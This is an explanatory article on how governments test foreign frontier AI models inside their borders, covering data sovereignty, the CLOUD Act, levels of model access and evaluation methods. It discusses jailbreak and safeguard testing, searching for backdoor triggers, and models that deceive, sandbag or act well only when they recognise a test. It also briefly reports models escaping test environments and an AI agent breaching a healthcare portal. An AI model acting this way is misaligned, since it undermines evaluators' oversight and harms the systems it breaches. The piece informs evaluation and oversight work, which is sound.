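# Testing foreign frontier AI models inside national borders: data sovereignty, secure enclaves and developer control

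## What is in-country testing of a foreign AI model?

In-country testing of a foreign AI model means that a government runs the model inside its own borders to test it, or at least keeps the test material there. Test material is the prompts, code, data and scoring methods that the tester supplies and may need to keep secret. The models are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese, so nearly every other government that wants to test one has to deal with a foreign supplier. In India the subject became pressing after 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding flaws in computer code. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public as too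 risky, and India was not on the list of countries with access.

A national cyber agency might want to run such a model on the source code of the country's payment system. The code probably contains mistakes that would let a thief move money or bring the system down, and the agency would like to find them first. In a similar real case, the National Payments Corporation of India reportedly asked for access to Mythos to look for unknown flaws in the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the system behind the country's digital payments, according to The Paypers, a trade publication.

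The model the agency would run is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To get an answer, a computer with specialised chips loads the weights into memory, takes in a text (here, some payment code with an instruction to look for exploitable mistakes) and calculates an output. This step is called inference, and a job of this size would need a great many rounds of it. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run inference without asking permission, and can also train the model further to change its behaviour.

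Mythos is a closed model, so Anthropic keeps the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, defines closed models as those that outsiders reach only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product or a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The agency would therefore send pieces of the payment system's code to a service and receive text back, without getting a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The agency could copy those weights onto a machine in its own building, disconnect it from the network and scan the code there without any foreigner seeing it, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

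The agency would also run into the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to prevent misuse. A request to find a hole in banking software looks much the same from a defender as from a thief, so a developer that blocks the thief will often block the agency too, unless it makes an exception. Safeguards also help explain why developers dislike handing over weights, because filters and monitoring are part of the service around the model and aren't included in the weights file. The weights do keep the effects of refusal training, but someone who can retrain the model can weaken or remove them.

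### Evaluating the model, and scanning with it

People use the word "test" for two activities in this debate. Evaluation means finding out whether the model itself has dangerous capabilities or hidden faults. Scanning means using the model to find weaknesses in the country's own systems, as in the payment example. Press reports often conflate the two. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) described three Indian payment firms that wanted to test Mythos and to detect vulnerabilities on their own systems, as if these were a single request. In November, Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quoted officials at India's IT ministry on how the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, would use its new access. "We will slowly route anything we want to test," they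 said, which describes scanning. The same article reports that the agency would concentrate at first on the model's capabilities and risks, which is evaluation.

An evaluation produces a finding about the model. Hurel and colleagues give four examples of what evaluators do:

- dangerous capability assessments, such as whether the model can help to build a chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack
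- propensity assessments, which look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage
- safeguard tests, in which evaluators try hard to get round the refusals and filters
- human uplift studies, which ask how far a model helps malicious people carry out harmful tasks in real life

The paper deals with private evaluators and had Google's support, but government institutes run similar tests. A government may also look for a backdoor, which is a behaviour planted in a model that only a particular trigger sets off.

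Scanning produces a list of vulnerabilities in software. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026), two large Indian technology companies, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, were checking how well their own products would withstand Mythos, not whether Mythos itself was safe. Infosys was also preparing patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

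The two activities call for different terms of access. An evaluator often wants the model with its safeguards off, to see what it can do, and wants it before release, while the developer can still change something. The payment agency wants a working product, with the safeguards relaxed just enough for defensive security work, and it will want each new version as soon as there is one. They also need to keep different things secret. An evaluator needs to keep its test questions from the developer, because a model trained on them will score well whatever its real ability. The payment agency needs to protect its source code and the model's output, which is arguably more dangerous than the code because it shows a reader where to attack. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) points out that Indian banks put uptime first and so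 cannot patch their systems quickly. A leaked list of flaws would stay useful to an attacker until the patching was done.

Scanning and evaluation overlap somewhat. An agency that plans to trust a foreign model with payment code has good reason to evaluate the model for hidden faults first, and a copy of a real national system can serve as a realistic test. But access for scanning does not automatically give a government what it needs for evaluation, or vice versa.

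Two government bodies that exist mainly for evaluation come up often in this subject. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published in July, moved responsibility for AISI to that department, which is at the centre of British government. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a small civilian unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of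 capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The unit had adopted the new name in that page's title by November 2026, but its agreements and most writing about it use the old one.

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed under these newer agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million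 a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

For CAISI, most of the models that matter are domestic, made by companies subject to its own government. AISI mostly tests models from companies subject to a foreign one. Both have also tested Chinese open-weight models, which requires no permission from the developer because the weights are public. CAISI has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on cyber tasks. AISI found that the two performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

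### Three parties and two secrets

The main difficulty in testing a closed model is getting permission, which three parties have to settle. In the payment example, the testing government is the one whose cyber agency wants to run the model. The developer is the company that built the model and holds its weights. The home government is that of the country where the developer is based, and it can restrict what the developer shares abroad.

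Two episodes from 2026 suggest that the developer's home government can affect in-country testing, even though it neither owns the model nor takes part in the test. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said in July that his government was discussing Mythos with the American authorities as well as with Anthropic. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) named US export restrictions as a key hurdle. Britain also faced US restrictions, although it is a close ally with an established institute, AISI. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried a Reuters summary of reporting by the Telegraph, said the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, and then reversed the request. If the Telegraph is right, the developers' willingness to cooperate was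 not enough while Washington objected.

Testing puts two secrets at risk, the developer's weights and the testing government's test material. Anyone who copies the weights gets the product of a very expensive training run, and can use the model without its filters and train away its refusals. The test material is the payment code if the agency is scanning, or the questions and scoring methods if it is evaluating, and it includes the results in both cases.

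The problem is hard because inference needs both secrets, the weights and the prompt, at once. The machine that runs the model ordinarily has to hold both in its memory in readable form. Encryption protects the payment code on a disk and in transit, but the chips have to work on the unencrypted code. Whoever has full control of the machine can therefore, in principle, read both secrets. If the developer runs the machine, the testing government has to trust the developer with its code, and if the government runs it, the developer has to trust the government with the weights. If a cloud company owns the hardware, both have to trust that company. Secure enclaves, which keep memory encrypted even against the machine's own operator, are an attempt to avoid having to choose whom to trust in this way.

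### Where the data is and who controls the machine

Data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty are often confused. Data residency means that data is stored, and sometimes processed, within a given country. Data localisation is a legal requirement for data residency. Data sovereignty is a state's effective legal and practical control over the data. A country can have both data residency and a localisation law but still lack sovereignty over the data.

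In May 2025 OpenAI introduced data residency in India and several other Asian markets. A year later, according to Outlook Business, customers could store their data in India, but inference still ran on servers overseas. A cyber agency that used such a service for the payment code would keep its files and chat history in the country. But each time it queried the model, the service would send the relevant code abroad, where it would be held in readable form in a foreign server's memory during processing. An auditor who checked only where the files were stored would miss this. India has since asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country, which would close this particular gap.

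Keeping both storage and processing inside the country would not resolve every concern, because legal control could remain largely foreign. Suppose the developer agrees to install the model in a data centre near the agency, and the code never crosses the border. The developer's engineers, or those of an American cloud company, still administer the machines, perhaps by logging in from abroad. An engineer with sufficient privileges could read what passes through memory. A court in the developer's country could order the company to produce any records it can reach, wherever they are, and that country's government could forbid it to keep supplying the service. Attari (2026), in *Sovereign AI isn't just where your data lives*, an opinion article on the technology site TechRadar, accordingly asks for control over data, infrastructure, governance and decisions. That demand is probably too broad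 for judging whether a particular test is acceptable.

A narrower version is enough for testing. It covers where the model runs and who can read, change or stop it there. Reading applies to the government's prompts and outputs and to the developer's weights. Changing the model includes replacing it with a new version, retraining it or adjusting its filters. If the developer can do this without notice, an evaluation finished in March may not describe the model that the payment agency is using in June. Stopping the model can be as simple as cancelling a password. The developer can do this on its own or on its home government's orders, and the agency could lose its scanner halfway through the code.

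A government can send inspectors into a building and bring the staff before its courts only if the building is on its own territory. But the administrators' passwords, the update channel and the legal permission to supply the service can all remain abroad after the machines have moved into the country.

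## Why do governments want the model inside their borders?

Officials who ask for a foreign model to run inside their country have five main reasons. They want to keep the test material and the weaknesses it reveals secret, to be out of reach of foreign legal orders, and to keep working if a link or service goes down. Some hope to influence the models and hear about new ones early, and some want test results that the developer could not shape. Running the model on a machine inside the country helps somewhat with most of these aims, but hardly at all with influence.

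### The Australian hearing of 18 September 2026

Officials from five parts of the Australian government raised most of these reasons at one Canberra hearing of a parliamentary inquiry on AI. Three months earlier, an OpenAI agent, a model that operates computers by itself, had breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system. The breach became known only in September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

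*'Matter of urgency'* (Information Age, 2026) reports evidence from Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyberintelligence agency, that ASD already uses the most advanced models available. But its access is "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", so she suggested hosting models in Australia for extra resilience. Changing supplier would not help much, according to the article, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are "several leagues ahead" of the rest.

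Bradshaw also wanted the companies to train models in Australia, and suggested the government could then force them to give it early access to the newest models, so it could test them and propose safety improvements. Although ASD is an intelligence agency with privileged access to the models, it admitted that at the time it was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about models that behaved abnormally or escaped their test environments.

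Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI and information officer, put it more bluntly. He said the department was very cautious about AI tools located abroad, because information could leak and Australia would not control the "kill switch". Defence could not work with offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the computing, the application, the data and the decision-making all in Australia. His concern was wartime, when the military has to be fully capable, and he did not mention testing. Defence would presumably apply the same rule to a test that used real military data.

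The other three witnesses talked mainly about training. Cameron Gifford, of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained models in Australia, which would also make it easier for the police to talk to them about misuse. Helen Wilson, of the industry department, hoped training would bring Australian experts home, and said the country's AI Safety Institute had already hired some from Silicon Valley. Jenna Priestley, of the Attorney-General's Department, said copyright law was the companies' "key concern" about training in Australia.

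Hosting and training are separate requests, although the witnesses often made them together. Hosting a model means putting its finished weights on machines in the country and answering prompts there, while training it means running the long calculation that sets those weights. A company could train a model in Queensland and still serve Canberra from Virginia, or train it in Texas and host it in Sydney. Hosting would address Bradshaw's worry about the link, and perhaps Crozier's about the switch. Training in the country would not address either worry by itself, but it would give the government bargaining power and keep it near a model that is still new.

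### Secrecy

A capable model can find weaknesses in well-protected government systems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reports that Mythos did so, though it was unclear whether an attacker could have exploited the vulnerabilities immediately. In that case, an American company's model produced a list of weaknesses for the American government. Any other government that scans its classified systems through a service in the United States creates a similar list on foreign machines. The same concern appears in India, where an unnamed person quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) thought advanced models were safe for sensitive work only inside the country or on a government-approved secure cloud.

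Local hosting keeps prompts and answers off international links and out of foreign data centres. The government can also vet the staff, inspect the building, keep its own record of who logged in, and destroy the disks when testing ends. These measures reduce the risk from spies and careless contractors.

Keeping a model inside national borders gives weaker protection against the company that runs the machines. Australia's planned cloud for top-secret data shows how much dependence on such a company a government will accept. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes the A$2 billion platform, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) will operate and which should be running in 2027. Such facilities meet Australia's rules on data isolation, and government accreditation requires security clearances for staff. But the American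 company still owns the chips and makes the operational decisions. A local data centre also won't stop a developer from using an evaluator's questions in its next round of training if the developer can read the logs.

### Foreign legal orders and the CLOUD Act

The foreign law that comes up most often in this debate is the American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data). It grew out of a 2013 warrant that American prosecutors served on Microsoft for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law by passing the Act in March 2018, after the Supreme Court had heard the case but before it ruled.

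Under the Act, a provider of communications or remote computing services must produce any data covered by a valid order that is in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored outside the United States. The Act can also apply to a foreign-owned provider that does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it.

Suppose an American cloud company runs a model in Mumbai for the agency that scans India's payment code, and keeps logs of the prompts. An American prosecutor investigating a theft through the payment system could get a warrant for those logs. If the company's staff can retrieve them, the company would have to produce them or challenge the warrant in court. If the agency runs the model itself, on machines that no American company can log into, the company would have no logs to produce.

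The Act is narrower than its reputation. It created no general right to search foreign servers, and prosecutors need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, to get the content of what a customer has stored. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells them to approach an organisation directly, instead of its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation. The Act does not oblige a provider to be able to decrypt data either, so a customer that holds its own keys can leave the provider with nothing readable. (This works for stored files but not for prompts during inference, so short retention of logs is important too.)

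A provider can also ask the court to cancel or narrow an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act's procedure for this applies only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and the other country has signed a special agreement with Washington. Britain's agreement has been in force since 2022 and Australia's since 2024. For other countries, the provider has to rely on older case law, under which judges weigh the two countries' interests.

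A government that fears espionage probably has more reason to worry about a different statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Orders under the act are secret, and it allows surveillance of foreign governments without suspicion of a crime.

Providers reply that they resist such orders and that such disclosures are rare. AWS says it has disclosed no business or government content stored outside the United States to the American government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux could not guarantee it, but said that it had never happened. Both statements can be true, but neither rules out future disclosures.

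Microsoft has made a firmer promise about orders to suspend a service. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the company pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations. The CLOUD Act gives no power to order a suspension, but other laws may. Merchant warns that American-operated data centres give Washington "jurisdictional hooks", which it could use to direct providers to restrict computing power already installed in Australia. Canberra would have some means to push back, because Australian courts have jurisdiction over the same buildings and contracts can add protection, but Merchant sees no guarantee that it would win.

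### Continuity

"Someone can turn it off" covers at least three failures. A cable or network can break. The company can withdraw the service, raise the price or change its acceptable-use rules. The company's government can also order it to stop. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models for about three weeks. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reported the end of the suspension.

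Hosting deals well with a broken link, provided that the model can run without contacting its developer. It deals with the other two only if the testing government has a working copy of the weights, the software that runs them and its own administrators. If a model in a Canberra data centre has to check a licence server in California every morning, it can be switched off from abroad. Even without that check, the government might be breaking its contract, or American law, if it kept using the model after an order to stop, and it could not expect further versions.

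After the June suspension, commentators in Australia warned about relying on American AI. Universities, agencies and health systems had built it into their work on the assumption "that access will persist", according to QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*. An article on The Strategist, a security commentary site, called the foreign off switch a vulnerability and proposed that Australia reserve part of its data centres' capacity for its own use and build its own model. Tinline (2026) makes a military version of the argument for Britain in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, writing that American defence technology comes "at the expense of sovereignty", but thinks that Britain can develop its own capabilities without giving up the alliance.

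Continuity of service is a strong reason to host a model that a government depends on, but a fairly weak reason to host one that it only wants to evaluate. If a service disappears halfway through an evaluation, the evaluators lose some days and may have to start again. A cyber agency that uses the model to scan new code every night would be exposed until the service returned, and an army that had built the model into its planning could be in serious trouble.

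### Influence and early knowledge

Four days before the hearing, Bradshaw told a summit in Canberra that Australia had an early warning system for cyber threats but nothing as formal for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). The official review of the OpenAI breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that developers see more of their models' abilities, behaviour and risks than anyone else does, which makes such a system hard to build from outside. The review also judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method.

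Hosting a model locally does little to help a government learn about dangerous abilities before release. By the time a company installs a model in another country, it has usually finished training and testing it, and may already be selling it. The main argument for local training is that it lets a government reach the developer earlier. The PM&C review recommends that Australia keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work there, in order to gain leverage over them. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, an article in *The Strategist*, calls for data centres for training so that the Americans need Australia as much as Australia needs them.

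Hosting a training site does not in itself let a government examine the model, however. The company can keep everyone else out of the computers, and the host may learn little beyond how much electricity they use. To learn about the model, the government needs a legal condition attached to the site. In October, a bipartisan parliamentary committee's early advice to the prime minister proposed requiring companies that train models in Australia to give the security agencies early access to new ones. The final report of the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in November, also backed conditions on companies that train there, along with reserved computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

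Merchant, who also wants Australia to host training, argues that Washington will allow this only if it trusts Australia not to use its jurisdiction over the machines against American interests. On this view, Australia's bargaining power comes from being indispensable and trusted, and threats would destroy it. Washington might see this plan's requirement of early access for Australian spies as exactly the use of jurisdiction it fears. The companies could also train their models elsewhere, and Merchant names Canada as the closest competitor. Whether the requirement is workable probably depends on whether the American government agrees to it in advance.

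Some local companies object to the plan. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that they told senators Australia should build up its own AI industry and not rely solely on American giants training models there.

Governments can also learn about safety problems early without hosting the model. The October advice suggested placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The PM&C review suggested secondments and recommended that the government consider compulsory safety reports with deadlines. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the June breach. Australia would have learned of that breach sooner under a reporting duty, but not by having a copy of the model in Canberra.

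### Results the developer cannot shape

The last motive applies mainly to evaluation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the independent verification of safety claims. AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation, so a developer could in principle decline.

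A developer that runs the model during a test can influence the result, sometimes without meaning to. It may update the model halfway through, tighten a filter after seeing the testers' questions, or give their queries more computing power than ordinary customers get. If the government runs the model on its own machines, it can test a single fixed version, repeat a test that gave an odd result, and keep its questions hidden from the developer.

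A government that tests a model inside its borders still depends on the developer for the weights. The developer could install a version that differs from the one it sells, and testers would have to compare the two by their behaviour, which is difficult when the public service adds filters. Excluding the developer can also make a test worse. Scores vary with the tools and instructions around a model, known as scaffolding, and RUSI notes that the laboratories admit this about their own evaluations. Testers who set a model up badly may conclude that it cannot do something it does easily when set up well.

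Verification does not always require the model to be in the country, either. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts, even if the models are not hosted in Europe. According to RUSI, companies are reluctant to open up to the office because it is a regulator. The powers may therefore be less useful in practice than they look, but companies are unlikely to be more willing to send the office their models' weights.

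### The case against local hosting

The largest costs that critics cite are for projects much bigger than testing a model. Merchant quotes an estimate of around US$500 billion to develop frontier models, and a proposal for government "AI factories" in Australia at A$4.5–5 billion over five years, which would at best buy models behind the frontier. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* cites a forecast that a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These costs are good arguments against building a national frontier model, but they have little bearing on whether a government could run somebody else's model on a few racks of chips in a secure room.

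Merchant's objection to domestic ownership of the data centres is more relevant. Australian providers such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud exist, but they are far smaller than the American cloud companies, none hosts a frontier model, and all need imported American chips. Replacing the American operator would still leave Australia dependent on an American chip supplier and would probably cost more.

Updates are a harder problem, and even a small installation cannot avoid them. A government that hosts a closed model on its own premises has to negotiate access and arrange a transfer again for every new version. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, a government's copy could, after half a year without an update, be no better at finding flaws than a model anyone can download.

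Australia has limited expertise in some areas. The Australian AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year, compared with the equivalent of A$132 million for AISI and A$11 million for Canada's institute. A team as small as Australia's could easily spend much of its effort keeping the machines running. Merchant recommends that the institute concentrate on national security evaluations. Australia is much stronger in cyber operations, where ASD has a ten-year programme worth A$9.9 billion, so the shortage of expertise affects evaluation more than scanning.

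Merchant proposes instead that Australia accept dependence on the United States and negotiate the terms. Washington would agree to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. Developers would agree to give the Australian government the same models as American agencies, without delay, including on classified systems. American cloud companies would guarantee capacity and prices in return for planning approvals and access to power. Unlike a single transfer of weights, these agreements could cover every new model.

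These agreements depend on the other side's willingness to keep them. America's technology agreement with Britain depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let Washington suspend it. Britain's understandings with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI go further than Australia's with Anthropic, but only partly cover secure government use. A developer's promise also fails if its government forbids the developer to keep it. Merchant argues that a network of public agreements makes a cut-off politically damaging, which is plausible, but an ally under attack would want a firmer guarantee.

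A government can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and no developer can cancel its access to a copy it already has. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards these models. They would be adequate for much routine scanning, if the government can accept that they are less capable than closed models and trust their origin. They are no substitute when the government wants to evaluate a closed model, because testing an open-weight model does not show what the closed one can do. The supply also depends on developers continuing to release the weights of capable models.

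Even Merchant, who argues that for most uses Australia should buy whatever inference is most economical, accepts that sensitive government and commercial work needs suitably secure inference inside the country. Scanning classified networks or payment code would surely count as sensitive. An evaluation that uses only invented test cases might not, and a remote service would then be cheaper and more up to date.

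## What access does a tester need, and what does the developer risk by granting it?

A cyber agency that scans payment code needs only to query the model with its safeguards relaxed. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, or whether it hides anything, may need to examine its internals. The developer's risk generally grows with how much it lets the evaluator see or change.

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. A tester with black-box access sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access adds the weights and every calculation that uses them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what belongs to each level. Its black-box category covers more than a customer's account provides. It can include a "helpful-only"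 version of the model, which was never trained to refuse, and a switch that turns the filters off. It can also include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

With grey-box access, a tester can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), read some activations (the intermediate numbers in the model's calculation), and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access adds the remaining activations and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if any number in the calculation changed slightly.

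A government can ask for white-box access to a model without asking for a copy of its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like on the model without copying the weights. If the developer runs the computer used for testing, though, it may learn which analyses the government is interested in.

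### What the main tests require

The four main kinds of national security test differ in how far outputs alone will take an evaluator.

| Test | Access that gives a useful result | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Outputs with safeguards off, tools, many attempts | Token probabilities for steadier estimates; fine-tuning for a better upper limit |
| Chemical and biological knowledge | Outputs with refusals off, chain of thought | A list of topics left out of training; fine-tuning to see whether the knowledge returns |
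| Robustness of safeguards | Outputs with safeguards on | The filters' scores and design |
| Hidden or deceptive behaviour | Outputs and chain of thought, for obvious cases only | Activations, gradients and weights |

In a cyber capability test, evaluators typically put the model in an isolated network with ordinary hacking tools and set it a task, such as stealing a file from a protected server. They can score this from the model's outputs alone, because it either gets the file or fails. The publicly sold version is poorly suited to this test because its filters may stop the attack, and the evaluators would then be measuring the filters. Charnock and colleagues add that the usage limits on an ordinary account can leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

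Testers need enough runs to detect rare successes. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in once in 100 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60 per cent. Evaluators who stopped there would probably report that the model cannot break in, while an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

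Token probabilities solve part of this problem. Evaluators can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. This is useful for short answers, such as a choice between four options, but much less useful for a long intrusion, where a huge number of command sequences would succeed. If the evaluators have built their tasks in advance, a cyber test may take only days. A realistic copy of a payment network takes much longer to build, but evaluators can start on it before the model arrives.

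Tests of chemical and biological knowledge usually begin with questions from experts. Safeguards are an even bigger obstacle here, because developers train models to refuse these questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A helpful-only version removes most of the refusals, and the chain of thought can show whether the model didn't know an answer or withheld it. Developers also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, and evaluators who know which topics are missing can interpret a low score better. If evaluators can also fine-tune the model, they can check whether a little extra training brings the ability back. This check matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or when the weights might leak.

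Evaluators test models with questions, but a high score doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. They therefore also run human uplift studies, which compare how people do at a task with and without the model. These studies need volunteers, supervision and safe substitutes for the dangerous steps, so they would be hard to fit into a week. A developer that allows only a few days of testing will probably get back question scores but no uplift results.

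Safeguard tests need the filters on. Evaluators can tell from outputs whether a particular bypass works, but they learn little from failing to find one, because black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). If they can see the filters' scores, they know which layer blocked a request and how narrowly, and can use this to improve the attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI this kind of help, including several versions of their filters, details of the design and known weaknesses. That took considerable trust, since a criminal could use the same information to get past the filters.

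Access to outputs alone is least adequate for finding backdoors. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 32 years, and the real trigger might be longer, or might be a date or topic. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find from outputs even for evaluators who have the full training data. With gradients, evaluators can do better than trial and error, because they can see which changes to an input would move the model towards unusual behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell classify gradient-based search as a grey-box method.

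Deception is also hard to test for because a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. The chain of thought sometimes reveals this, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Evaluators with access to the model's activations can train a probe, a simple program that looks for an internal pattern associated with, say, lying.

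Tlaie and Farrell's criticism that black-box testing amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe" is unfair to cyber tests, where evaluators can see whether the model broke in. It applies much better to deception tests that rely on what the model says. However, the evidence that deep access would work better comes mostly from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

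Even an evaluator with deep access must trust the developer to supply the right model and honest information about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

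### How much time evaluators get

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get far less. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than the code's 20 days.

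Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have, but cannot design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that failed. A short test is therefore much better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into the server on the first day, the evaluators have confirmed the danger and don't need the remaining time.

Developers have reasons to keep tests short. Their staff have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, usually in the busy weeks before a release, and a longer test may delay that release. The model may also change during a month of testing, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use.

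Deeper access can save some time. For example, token probabilities give a less noisy result from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators typically need more time to use extra access, and can do little with extensive technical information if they have only a week to read it.

The American government has arranged longer access for itself. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials can ask participating developers for up to 30 days with any model that crosses a secret threshold, before its first release to "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this when the White House completed the framework in August. A foreign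 government that wants the model installed on its own territory first would have to install it within whatever time it gets, or arrange the installation beforehand.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

The agreements CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 are probably the best public indication of what a developer will grant a government it trusts. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which cyber and biological tests need.

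The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where staff with security clearances can use secret test material, such as a software flaw known only to an intelligence agency. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That figure is a total for its work up to that date, not a count of tests under the new agreements. It is also hard to compare with AISI's 30 models, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times.

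The announcement contains nothing about weights, activations, a minimum testing period or who runs the machines in a classified test. On the public evidence, the American government gets very good black-box access. It may well get more in private, but another government cannot cite the announcement as a precedent for receiving weights.

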